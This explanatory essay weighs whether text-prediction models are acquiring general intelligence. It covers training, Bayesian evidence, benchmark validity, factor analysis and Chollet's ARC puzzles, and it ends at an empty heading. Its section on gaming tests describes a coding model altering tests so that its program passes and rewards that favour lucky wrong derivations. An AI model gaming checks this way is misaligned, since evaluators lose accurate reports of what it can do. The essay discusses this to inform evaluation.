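# How to Judge Whether Text-Prediction Models Are Acquiring General Intelligence, and Which Tests Can Be Gamed

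## What text prediction trains a model to do, and why its answers are ambiguous evidence

A text-prediction model is a language model whose first and usually largest stage of training is predicting the next piece of a text. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. People wrote much of the text, so a model that continues it well will often produce answers that look like the work of a thinking person. It is hard to tell from the answers alone whether the model is acquiring general intelligence or only getting better at imitating the writing of intelligent people.

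"General intelligence" has no agreed definition. Some people mean broad competence, which is doing well at most of the intellectual tasks that people do. Others mean efficient learning, which is needing little practice to handle a new task. Still others mean the ability to work out explanations that were not already in the training text. Under any of these definitions, an observer has to judge from what the model does, and so has to know what the training rewards.

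### Predicting the next token

Developers first cut the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by Gwern about OpenAI's model GPT-3, uses the example "Jefferson was President after…". Suppose the text continues with "Washington". If the model gave that word a probability of one half, its penalty is 1 bit (minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability); if it gave one eighth, the penalty is 3 bits. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that "Washington" would have received a slightly higher probability, and repeats the process for the next token. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model this way on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

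The penalty doesn't depend on how the model arrived at its probability. The model may have stored that exact sentence, learned that the two names tend to appear together, or formed something like an ordered list of presidents. All three get the same score on this token, and their scores differ only on other text.

Gwern describes what a model learns as the penalty, measured in bits per character, falls. Guessing at random gives a penalty of 8 bits. Learning how often letters and spaces occur lowers it to about 5, learning spelling and punctuation lowers it to between 3 and 4, and learning which words tend to appear together lowers it to just under 3. At around 2 bits the sentences start to make sense, and somewhere between 1 and 2 the output sounds human for a few sentences at a time. People score about 0.7 on the same task.

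The gap between a fluent model and a person on this scale is small, but it covers many kinds of mistakes. A model that chose "he" or "she" at random would score less than 0.02 bits per character worse than one that always chose correctly, though any reader would notice the mistake. Having ice cream melt in a freezer, or a dead character speak ten sentences later, would add even less to the average penalty. That average is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can reason, so researchers mostly look at its answers instead.

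### What later training adds

"Trained on text completion" fairly describes this first stage, which developers call pretraining, but not a current chatbot as a whole, because developers follow pretraining with post-training. In some post-training, the model continues to learn by imitation, this time from example dialogues. The two main kinds that go beyond imitation score the model's outputs, and they differ in where the score comes from.

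One method uses human preferences. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 mentions crowd workers who help to improve the company's models by, among other things, selecting the answers they prefer. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that human judgements train a reward function, which then scores the model's output automatically. People therefore need not judge every answer. The model learns to write answers that score well, and the score is an estimate of what the raters would have liked.

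The other kind uses tasks that a program can check, such as a sum with a known answer or code that must pass a set of tests. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes this training in unusual detail. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and scoring rules give each a reward. Training then makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. For tasks that require the model to use software tools, DeepSeek generated more than 1,800 practice environments and 85,000 prompts. The target is a result rather than human text, so the model can get credit even if no person would have written the steps that led to it.

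The share of computing used for post-training has grown quickly, at least at some companies. DeepSeek reported that post-training took 5,000 of V3's 2.788 million GPU hours, or about 0.2%. A year later, it reported that V3.2's post-training computing budget was more than 10% of the computing used for pretraining. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) claims that post-training its coding model took more computing than pretraining the base model. That is a company's claim about its own specialised product, though, and *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that pretraining still took most of the GPU hours for the open model Olmo 3.

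A training stage's share of the computing can differ from its share of the learning, though. Every token of pretraining text carries some information, whereas a long task that ends in a pass or a fail gives at most one bit. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that for tasks at the edge of what current systems can do, reinforcement learning (training from scores, as in both kinds above) yields something like a millionth as much information per unit of computing as pretraining. A few bits can still matter a good deal if they select among habits the model already has.

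There is some direct evidence that post-training depends on pretraining in this way. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) divided a fixed training budget between the two in different proportions. When the budget was small, results were best if nearly all of it went to pretraining, because reinforcement learning could not make up for weak pretraining. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. That model is tiny by current standards, and the percentages may not apply to large ones.

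But reinforcement learning can also teach a model to use worked solutions in its training text that prediction alone uses badly. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) proves this for a simple mathematical case in which the text mixes worked solutions with bare answers. When fewer than a third of the examples show the working, a model trained by prediction alone has difficulty learning the task. Reinforcement learning then brings it to perfect accuracy in a number of rounds that grows only with the logarithm of the ratio of bare answers to worked ones. So a current model is more than an imitator of its training text, but that text still matters after post-training.

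### Two explanations of a good answer

Suppose a model explains clearly and correctly why ice floats. The same words could come from a model that can represent the densities of water and ice and infer that ice floats, or from one that has learned what people with that ability write when asked about ice. Thousands of teachers have answered the question, so a model that predicts their answers well would also give a good answer.

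A model can use both recall and general methods, and the balance can differ from topic to topic. For example, a network can store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would take up, as Gwern points out, so early in training storing them takes less space. But it cannot store every sum on the internet, and with enough examples, the most compact way to predict them all is to learn addition. A model partway to learning it might add small numbers by recall and large ones by method, or be unable to add large ones at all.

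A model cannot predict some text well without working something out. This is the best reply to the common objection that a system trained only to predict text could never get past imitation. Sutskever's example, which *Can LLMs Reason by Predicting the Next Word?* quotes from a public conversation in 2023, is a detective novel whose last page reads "that person's name is…". To predict the name reliably, a reader has to follow the clues. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point with a transcript in which a physics professor thinks in silence and then answers a student. The answer depends on thinking that does not appear in the transcript.

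Predicting a text can even require more ability than writing it. A doctor who records that a patient came in with a cough and then developed a fever only has to write down what happened. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* says that predicting "fever" requires some theory of the disease. If that is right, a model that predicts text is not limited to the ability of the people who wrote it.

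Scott Alexander adds in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that an objective does not determine what happens inside the system it shapes. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but a person doing algebra is not thinking about reproduction. He also cites Anthropic research which found that Claude predicts line breaks using a mechanism very different from a table of which word tends to follow which. Claude tracks its position in the line with spiral-shaped structures in a six-dimensional space, which it rotates to compare quantities.

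These arguments seem to me-too strong a conclusion only when people stretch them from "can" to "does".

A perfect predictor of a detective novel would have to solve the case, but no actual model is a perfect predictor, and a famous novel is a bad test because reviews and plot summaries in the training text may reveal the murderer. Gwern found the argument logically sound but for a long time unconvincing, because many methods would produce intelligence in theory given unlimited resources. The necessary text might not exist, the models might be too small, or they might keep absorbing facts and surface patterns without learning anything deeper. Because of GPT-3, Gwern came to think these obstacles were smaller than they had looked. The argument establishes that training on prediction does not rule out intelligence, but we would still have to examine a particular model to find out whether it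 is intelligent.

### How much a sign is worth

A sign here means an observable behaviour that someone takes as evidence of a capacity. Its value as evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the sign if the capacity is present divided by its probability if the capacity is absent.

If 200 of 1,000 models have some capacity, the probability that a model has it before any test (the prior) is 0.2. Suppose a sign of the capacity appears with probability 0.9 in models that have it and 0.1 in models that lack it, a likelihood ratio of 9. Then 180 of the 200 show the sign, and so do 80 of the other 800. The probability that a model showing the sign has the capacity (the posterior) is 180/260, or about 0.69.

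Now suppose that training has targeted the sign, and that models without the capacity show it with probability 0.8. The same 180 models with the capacity still show the sign, but so do 640 of the 800 without it. The posterior is 180/820, or about 0.22, barely above the 0.2 from before the test. The likelihood ratio has dropped to 1.125. It would take about nineteen independent signs this weak to match one with a ratio of 9, and signs produced by the same training are unlikely to be independent.

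The behaviour is the same in both cases, so an observer cannot tell from the transcript alone which calculation applies. They also need to know something about the training.

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Holding the prior fixed also favours the sceptic, because training a model to show a sign of an ability sometimes builds the ability too. Practice at checkable mathematics problems, for example, may well make a model better at mathematics. If the same training had raised the prior from 0.2 to 0.5, the posterior would be about 0.53 even with the weak sign. Many disputes about test results are about whether training produced the ability or only the sign.

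This problem is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." When developers aim for a sign of a capacity, the sign tends to become common among systems that lack the capacity, and the likelihood ratio falls towards 1.

### Three routes to gaming

Gaming a test here means passing it in a way that doesn't require the capacity being tested, whether or not anyone intends it. This can happen when a model imitates its training text, when developers train it for the test, or when the model exploits the scoring.

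A model can imitate understanding without anyone intending it to. People who understand a subject show it in their writing when they qualify their claims, point out that a question makes no sense, or admit what they do not know. A model trained on that writing can learn when such phrases tend to occur without having whatever led the writers to use them. Training text also no longer comes only from people. Anthropic lists synthetic data from other models among the training material for Sonnet 5, so a model may also be imitating the habits of earlier models.

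Developers who train towards a test are often just trying to make a better product. If customers like an assistant that asks sensible questions, raters will prefer responses that ask them, and post-training will make such responses more frequent. The developer has then turned a measure into a target, which Goodhart's law warns about, perhaps without thinking of the behaviour as a test. A company acts more deliberately when it builds practice tasks that resemble a well-known benchmark and then reports its score on that benchmark.

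Exploiting the scoring is different because the model's own behaviour gets a high score without the ability the score is meant to measure. A coding model that must make a program pass its tests can fix the program or alter the tests. Milder forms are harder to see. For reasoning tasks, *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes rewards based on the outcome, with adjustments for length and for consistent use of one language. A faulty derivation that happens to reach the right number can therefore earn as much as a sound one.

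Each of these problems needs a different precaution. Test questions written after training ended protect against stored answers, but they do little about a model that has practised thousands of questions of the same type. Keeping a behaviour out of the training targets would help with that, though outsiders can rarely check whether a developer has done so. Neither precaution helps much if the model can access the answer key during the test. In that case, someone has to read through what the model did.

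## The case that broad competence is the evidence

People who take broad competence as the evidence argue that success across enough different fields becomes hard to explain unless the system has general ability, even if any single test can be gamed. A model that passes a law exam may have absorbed many past exams, but those explain very little of what it can do if it also proves theorems, works through medical cases and repairs unfamiliar software.

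### From Turing's game to the *Nature* comment

Alan Turing, the British mathematician, gave an early version of this argument in 1950. In his imitation game, now usually called the Turing test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. The interrogator can bring up almost any subject, and Turing's sample questions included requests for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. Turing also answered the objection that a machine could do all this without thinking. We can't observe other people's thinking either, so we infer it from what they say and do, and he saw no good reason to treat machines differently.

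The test has been the main benchmark for machine intelligence ever since, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. Models can now pass it. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego reports that judges in a March 2025 study there took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they identified the real people as human.

Passing the Turing test is weaker evidence of general intelligence than it would have been in 1950. A model trained on human writing and then on example dialogues is more likely to pass without general ability than the machines Turing had in mind. The test also works poorly for systems more capable than people, because a judge could tell that a system was a machine if it answered every question faster and better than any person.

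GPT-4 made the argument from breadth prominent again. In 2023, Microsoft researchers published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, credits the paper with making explicit the claim that large language models have a form of general intelligence. Its evidence was that GPT-4 could solve new tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. The paper is mostly of historical interest now that much better models exist, but people still argue about whether success on many tasks shows one general capacity.

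In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that current language models have general intelligence insofar as individual people have it. They make this claim without the hedge in the word "sparks". They look for breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within each domain.

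As Johnson describes it, they consider a "cascade" of increasingly demanding evidence rather than one decisive test. The lowest tier, at the level of the Turing test, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They judge that the leading models have reached the first two tiers and don't demand the third because so few people would meet it.

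Much of their case is that critics set requirements for machines that they don't set for people. General intelligence doesn't require perfection, since experts make mistakes in their own fields. It doesn't require mastery of every task, which no individual has. It also doesn't require a humanlike way of working or performance beyond the human level. Models state falsehoods confidently, but people have false memories and cognitive biases. Models lack bodies, but the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it.

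Each of these exclusions is hard to dispute on its own. The argument is also stronger than an argument from any one tier if the pieces of evidence are independent. In the earlier example, one sign with a likelihood ratio of 9 raised the probability of the capacity from 0.2 to 0.69. A second sign of the same strength would raise it to 0.95 if it were independent of the first, but would leave it at 0.69 if it only repeated the first. The strength of the argument therefore depends heavily on how far success in one field is separate evidence from success in another.

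An olympiad medal is good evidence of wide competence in a person because we know what medallists are generally like, and they can nearly always do primary-school arithmetic. The same inference is less safe for a model. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* asks why a system that beats people on advanced mathematics sometimes fails elementary problems, or answers a question perfectly in one wording and struggles with it in another. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses an extreme possibility that the philosopher Susan Schneider calls "savant" AI, which is superhuman in some applications and far below human ability in others. If such systems are possible, passing an expert-level test doesn't show that a model would pass easier ones.

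*Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the comment, makes a different complaint, which is that the comment switches from "general intelligence" to "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as though the two were the same. Many people now use "AGI" for a system with particular economic or technological effects. A model could have the kind of general intelligence an ordinary person has and still have none of those effects.

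In *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects that the comment treats people and models as two black boxes and compares their outputs. Vannacci argues that we know how a model works, since developers optimised it to predict tokens, and that this explains its behaviour without any appeal to intelligence. On this view, showing otherwise would require evidence that the known mechanism can't fully account for what the model does.

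Vannacci is right that imitation is an alternative explanation for a model's answers that we don't have for a person's. But the standard of proof he proposes is too strict. As Scott Alexander's comparison with evolution suggests, we can't tell from the training objective what procedures the model learned. And a full account of a brain's neurons would presumably explain everything its owner did, but we wouldn't take that as proof that the owner was unintelligent.

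### Scoring breadth against human abilities

Chen and colleagues leave the reader to judge how much breadth is enough. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues try to quantify it. They define AGI as an AI that at least matches the mental abilities of a well-educated adult in both breadth and strength.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory to decide which abilities count. Psychologists derived the theory from more than a century of results on human ability tests. It puts general intelligence at the top of a hierarchy, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and many narrow abilities, such as remembering a list, at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests given individually to people follow its design. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt it into ten broad abilities worth 10 points each, so a score of 100% means AGI.

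| Ability | One kind of task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain the aims of the Congress of Vienna | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find a warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve an algebra or calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in order | 2 | 4 |
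| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Match a shape to its rotated copy | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a passage quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each ability's 10 points are further divided. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, induction is worth 4, deduction and theory of mind (working out what other people believe) are worth 2 each, and planning and adaptation are worth 1 each. GPT-5 got half the points for induction and none for adaptation. GPT-4 scored zero on all five, although two years earlier the "Sparks" paper had described the same model as able to solve new problems. This discrepancy suggests that the results depend a good deal on who chooses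 the problems.

The definition specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and anyone may assess a model with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a developer to train on the exact questions, but Hendrycks and colleagues accept that it also means two graders can reach different scores. They say that the tests are specific to English and that other weightings would be reasonable. They also recommend reporting the whole profile because the total can mislead.

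The zeros for long-term memory storage are the most striking part of that profile. A person can read a report on Monday and discuss it on Friday, but a model whose weights stay fixed keeps nothing from a conversation unless the text is included in its input again. Developers work around this by giving models very long inputs or software that searches stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" because they use a strength in one area to cover for a weakness in another, which makes the system look more general than it is. They expect these workarounds to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

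Whether the zero disqualifies a model depends on what we want the definition to do. Chen and colleagues could reply that intelligence doesn't require a humanlike memory. They could cite Henry Molaison, who lost the ability to form lasting new memories after brain surgery in 1953 and needed care for the rest of his life, yet still scored above average on an intelligence test. His case suggests that a severe memory deficit can make someone much less capable without making them unintelligent. But Molaison had spent 27 years learning in the ordinary way before the operation, so his case is weak evidence about a system that never had a humanlike memory.

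Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets a system's excellent mathematics make up for having no memory. He instead raises each score to a power p, takes the mean, and then takes the p-th root. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and lowering p gives low scores more weight. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is based on multiplying the scores together. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more. Fourati's summary measure averages the results from p = −1 to p = 1.

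GPT-5 then drops from 58% (its score in the first version of the definition) to 24%, and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%. The size of the drop is less informative than it looks, because any score of zero makes a geometric mean zero, however good the other nine scores are. Fourati therefore replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16. With a minimum of 1%, it would have been about 39. A barely detectable memory and a completely absent one would be almost the same in practice, but they get very different scores.

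Fourati also notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on a hard test of abstract reasoning, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak support for preferring the measure, because GPT-5 did much better on many other tests. But his basic objection to averaging doesn't depend on the exact number. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of definitions of AGI, reaches the same conclusion without averaging. If a model must match a well-educated adult across the whole profile of abilities, the 2025 models fail because their profiles are uneven. The audit adds that the underlying theory of human abilities was developed independently, but the adaptation to machines and the weights were chosen for this purpose.

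Later models may score higher. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, argue that closing most of the remaining gap will take only ordinary research and engineering. Khoja, who helped write the definition, puts a 50% probability on a model reaching a score of 95 by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. Part of that rise could come from adding components, such as a memory module worth up to 10 points. People who see general intelligence as a set of abilities would count this as real progress, but those who see it as one capacity behind the abilities might not.

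### Measuring generality without intelligence

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) avoid that disagreement by dropping intelligence as the thing to measure. They separate three assumptions that people often make together, and they think only the first, generality, is worth keeping. Generality is the aim that a system should do well across many tasks. Stability is the belief that a fixed set of tasks can represent ability. Realism is the belief that intelligence is a real property that explains the performance.

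They define a model's generality as its expected performance over an environment of tasks:

E(M) = the average of f(t) over tasks t drawn from Q

Here f(t) is the model's performance on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q describes how often each task comes up. Suppose a model scores 0.9 on translation, 0.6 on coding and 0.5 on arithmetic. If those tasks make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the environment, its generality is 0.73. If translation and arithmetic swap percentages, it falls to 0.61. The measure involves no claim about minds, but someone has to choose Q, and if that is the developer, it can pick tasks that suit its model.

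To show that generality doesn't need the other assumptions, Dhar and colleagues imagine three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first optimises performance across all the sports. The second prepares a robot only for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The third looks for a single "athletic intelligence" behind all three sports and finds that no such thing can meet their conflicting demands. The second robot's failure is a fair warning about benchmarks. But the third engineer fails because the story assumes that the sports' demands conflict, and whether language models' skills conflict in this way is an empirical question.

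They also report that models with higher scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, don't reliably do better on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. This supports their claim that "intelligence" tests are poor predictors of usefulness, but people may also vote for qualities that have little to do with ability, such as a pleasant tone.

A simple average hides where a model fails, so one proposal adds a measure of generality, defined as 1 divided by how widely a system's successes are spread when plotted against task difficulty. A general system should handle everything up to some level of difficulty and fail at everything harder, whereas a specialist succeeds and fails all over the range. Taken literally, though, the formula penalises ability. Suppose one system solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder, and another solves every task up to difficulty 4. The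 second system's spread is eight times as large, so it scores one eighth as much for generality, even though it can do everything the first can and more. The measure would need a correction for overall ability before anyone could use it to compare models.

Their broader proposal is still attractive for someone choosing a model for known kinds of work. It is less helpful for judging whether good results will carry over to tasks outside the environment the evaluator sampled. A common ability behind the results would give some reason to expect them to carry over, so researchers have looked for evidence of one in the scores.

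### Whether the tests measure what they claim to

A set of scores can reveal a common ability only if the individual tests measure something. A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the property it is meant to measure. GSM8K, for example, is a benchmark of school math word problems meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, and its score is the share of final answers that match exactly. A model could score badly because it reasons poorly or because it writes the right answer in the wrong format.

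Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed the construct validity of 445 published benchmarks, meaning how well each one measures what it claims to measure. They selected the benchmarks from 46,114 articles at leading conferences, using keyword and automated screening followed by review by 29 experts. About 78% of the selected articles defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but 48% of those definitions were contested, because the term has many possible meanings or no clear one. Only 53% of the articles gave evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results.

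The choice of questions is also a problem. About 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on questions that were easy to obtain. For instance, an exam that students sit without calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable, so a good score doesn't show that a model can handle larger numbers.

The review judged benchmarks by what researchers reported, and a badly documented benchmark may still be a good test. Reviewers also disagreed on some judgements. When two of them read the same article, their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect. Even so, the results are a problem for anyone who treats each of fifty high scores as a demonstration of ability.

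A defender of breadth can answer that the errors should partly cancel out. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that one flawed mathematics benchmark is a poor guide to mathematical ability, but many of them together should give a better estimate. Adding tests helps with errors that differ from one test to the next, but it doesn't remove an influence that raises all the scores together.

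### Many scores, perhaps one ability

Psychologists have faced this question since at least 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed a single general factor, *g*, to explain the pattern. Researchers usually look for such a factor using factor analysis.

Suppose a group of models takes tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and coding, and each pair of tests has a correlation of 0.64. (A correlation of 1 means that scores on the two tests rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.) We then assume that each score, on a standard scale, has this form:

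score = loading × factor + remainder

The factor is an unobserved quantity that differs from model to model, the loading is how strongly a test depends on it, and the remainder is specific to that test. If the remainders are unrelated to the factor and to one another, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.8 on all three tests fit exactly, because 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The factor then accounts for 0.8², or 64%, of the variation in each test's scores.

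The perfect fit is weak evidence for a single factor, because we chose three loadings to match three correlations and had no others left to check the fit. With four tests, there are six correlations but only four loadings, so a single factor can fail to fit.

A single factor can fit test scores well without being an ability. Suppose that training compute improves vocabulary, arithmetic and coding by separate routes. Each score depends on compute with a loading of 0.8, and the three skills have nothing else in common, so each pair of scores correlates at 0.64. Factor analysis would find one factor with loadings of 0.8, but that factor would be compute. Similarly, among children aged five to fifteen, reading skill, sprinting speed and shoe size would all correlate because all three increase with age, and those correlations wouldn't show that a general ability underlies them.

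Model size has a similar effect on real data, according to Kearns. He compared three statistical approaches using the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of benchmark scores. Ordinary factor models ignore size, and they produced a dominant factor that appeared to stand in for it. Scaling-law models predict performance from size but ignore errors in the benchmarks. In Kearns's own "structured capabilities model", size influences a set of underlying abilities, which in turn influence the scores with some error. This model fitted the data better than the factor models after he adjusted for complexity, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than the scaling-law models did.

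This is good evidence against reading the first factor in a table of scores as general intelligence, but it isn't evidence that the models lack general ability, because size may produce that ability. If larger models do better at everything because they have learned more general methods, removing the effect of size also removes the effect of those methods. The correlations alone don't show whether size leads to more general methods or improves many separate skills.

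To study how the general factor has changed over time, Krakauer collected scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, although 58% of the entries were missing. For 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks, a single dimension explained 90% of the variance, compared with the 40–60% typical of human tests. An earlier study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac found 66%, and they preferred to call the result achievement rather than intelligence. The AI researcher François Chollet similarly holds that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can raise with enough training data.

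Two things make the 90% less impressive. Krakauer used principal component analysis, which is related to factor analysis but tends to give higher figures. In the three-test example, the first principal component would account for 76% of the variance rather than 64%. His sample also ranged from Llama 2, an open model from 2023, to much later systems such as OpenAI's o1-preview. Later models tend to be better at everything, so a wide range of release dates is enough to produce strong correlations.

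Krakauer therefore removed the part of each score that a straight-line trend over time could predict. All ten correlations between the five benchmarks were still positive, and the first component still explained 77% of the variance. Models that score well for their date in one field therefore tend to score well for their date in the others, which is the best statistical reply that defenders of breadth have. But it doesn't fully answer the objection about size. At any date, some companies spend far more on training than others, and their models could beat the trend on every test for that reason.

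The "fall" in Krakauer's title came after September 2024, when models trained to reason at length before answering began to appear. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models from the last period. Krakauer takes this as a sign that models are becoming more specialised. But the last period has only four models, as he acknowledges. With four models and four tests, the first component would explain about 60% of the variance on average even if the scores were unrelated, so we can conclude almost nothing from the 64%.

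He finds further evidence of specialisation in the correlations that remain after removing the first component. Seven of the ten are negative, and the average is −0.24. The method itself produces most of this negative correlation. When five tests load almost equally on a component, removing it leaves each model with remainders that add up to nearly zero, so if one is high the others have to be lower. With equal variances, this forces the average correlation to be −0.25. But competition mathematics stays positively correlated with graduate-level science questions, and school arithmetic with writing code. These exceptions suggest some narrower groups of skills below the general factor, though the evidence again comes from only 19 models.

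Defenders of breadth could also say that the debate over factors misses their point, and I think they would be largely right. A factor describes how models differ from one another. If every model were equally good at everything, there would be no general factor because the scores wouldn't vary, but the models would be no less competent. Chen and colleagues need only show that a particular model can do a wide range of things well. Breadth alone, however, doesn't show that the model will cope with something outside that range. A more direct check would be to train a model further in one field, such as mathematics, and see whether it improves in others that the new training didn't cover.

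## The case that learning unfamiliar tasks from few examples is the evidence

A test score shows what a system can do, but not how much practice it needed. François Chollet argued in his 2019 paper "On the Measure of Intelligence" that skill is therefore a poor measure of intelligence. A developer can produce skill at almost any fixed task by supplying more training data or building knowledge of the task into the system. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

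Suppose two systems both reach 80% accuracy on a new family of puzzles, one after 5 examples and the other after 50,000. An ordinary benchmark would give them the same score. Chollet would call the first much more intelligent, so long as neither started with more relevant knowledge or practice. If the first had already practised on a million similar puzzles, it might have used the 5 examples only to work out which familiar rule to apply.

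### Chollet's formula

Chollet made this idea precise with algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in something by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. In slightly simplified form, his measure is:

intelligence = the average, over all tasks in the scope, of skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The full version also weights tasks by importance and averages over the different courses of training a system might receive.

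The scope is the set of tasks we care about, so a system can be intelligent at board games and bad at everything else. Skill is the level of performance we require, 0.8 in the example.

Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the training examples don't supply. Suppose the shortest program that solves the puzzles well enough is 1,000 bits long, and getting to it from the simplest program that fits the training examples takes another 600 bits. The generalisation difficulty is then 600/1,000, or 0.6. If the test only repeated the training examples, it would be close to 0, and passing would provide almost no evidence of general intelligence.

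Priors are the share of the solution that the system already has before training. If the solution takes 1,000 bits to describe on its own, but only 700 when the description can refer to the untrained system, the system's priors are 0.3.

Experience is the relevant information that training provides and the system doesn't have yet. Chollet adds this up over every step of training and divides it by the same 1,000 bits. Information the system fails to absorb counts again when the next example provides it, so slow learners accumulate a large total.

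The fast system in our example might get 100 relevant bits from each of its 5 examples, which makes its experience 0.5. The slow one might have an average of 10 bits still to gain from each of its 50,000 examples, which makes its experience 500. If both have priors of 0.3, the first scores 0.8 × 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.6 on this task, and the second scores 0.8 × 0.6 ÷ 500.3, or about 0.001.

Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. The formula is more useful as a list of what a fair test must control.

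The formula also doesn't specify when to start counting experience, which has no upper limit, whereas priors are a share of the solution and can't exceed 1. A model might come out of pretraining with 90% of the solution and learn the rest from 5 examples. If we start counting after pretraining, it scores 0.8 × 0.6 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.48, close to the fast learner's score. If we start before pretraining, all the relevant text it slowly absorbed counts as experience, and its score could be hundreds of times lower. One argument for starting after pretraining is that evolution shaped human brains before birth, and Chollet treats what people are born with as priors. But people also learn from far less text than models do, which is a reason to count pretraining as experience.

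*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, raises a more basic doubt. It accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but questions whether our broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces entirely to it. An old judge may learn new software slowly and still reason better about a hard case than any of their colleagues. But learning is better evidence than the judge's kind of competence that a model isn't only imitating, because a model can't imitate the solution to a puzzle if nobody has written one.

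### What an ARC puzzle asks for

Chollet's paper came with a set of such puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. The grids have up to 30 × 30 cells and ten colours. The puzzles avoid language and assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as that objects hold together and that a shape has an inside and an outside.

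Here is an invented puzzle in the same style. In the first pair, the input has a hollow green square and a single red cell outside it. In the output, the red cell is gone and red fills the inside of the square. Several rules fit this pair, including "fill green shapes with red", "fill shapes with the colour of the loose cell" and "fill the largest shape".

The second input has a small green rectangle, a larger green shape with a gap in its outline, and a loose blue cell. In the output, blue fills the rectangle, and the shape with the gap is still empty. So the fill colour comes from the loose cell, and which shape gets filled doesn't depend on size. The remaining rule is to fill every closed shape with the loose cell's colour and then remove that cell.

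The test input has two closed shapes, one open shape and a loose yellow cell. A solver who has worked out the rule fills both closed shapes with yellow, even though neither example had more than one. Every cell of the answer must be right. Most people would find this easy. A program that only looked for the nearest match among stored puzzles would have trouble, because the puzzle combines ideas that may not appear together in any of them.

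### From static puzzles to unexplained games

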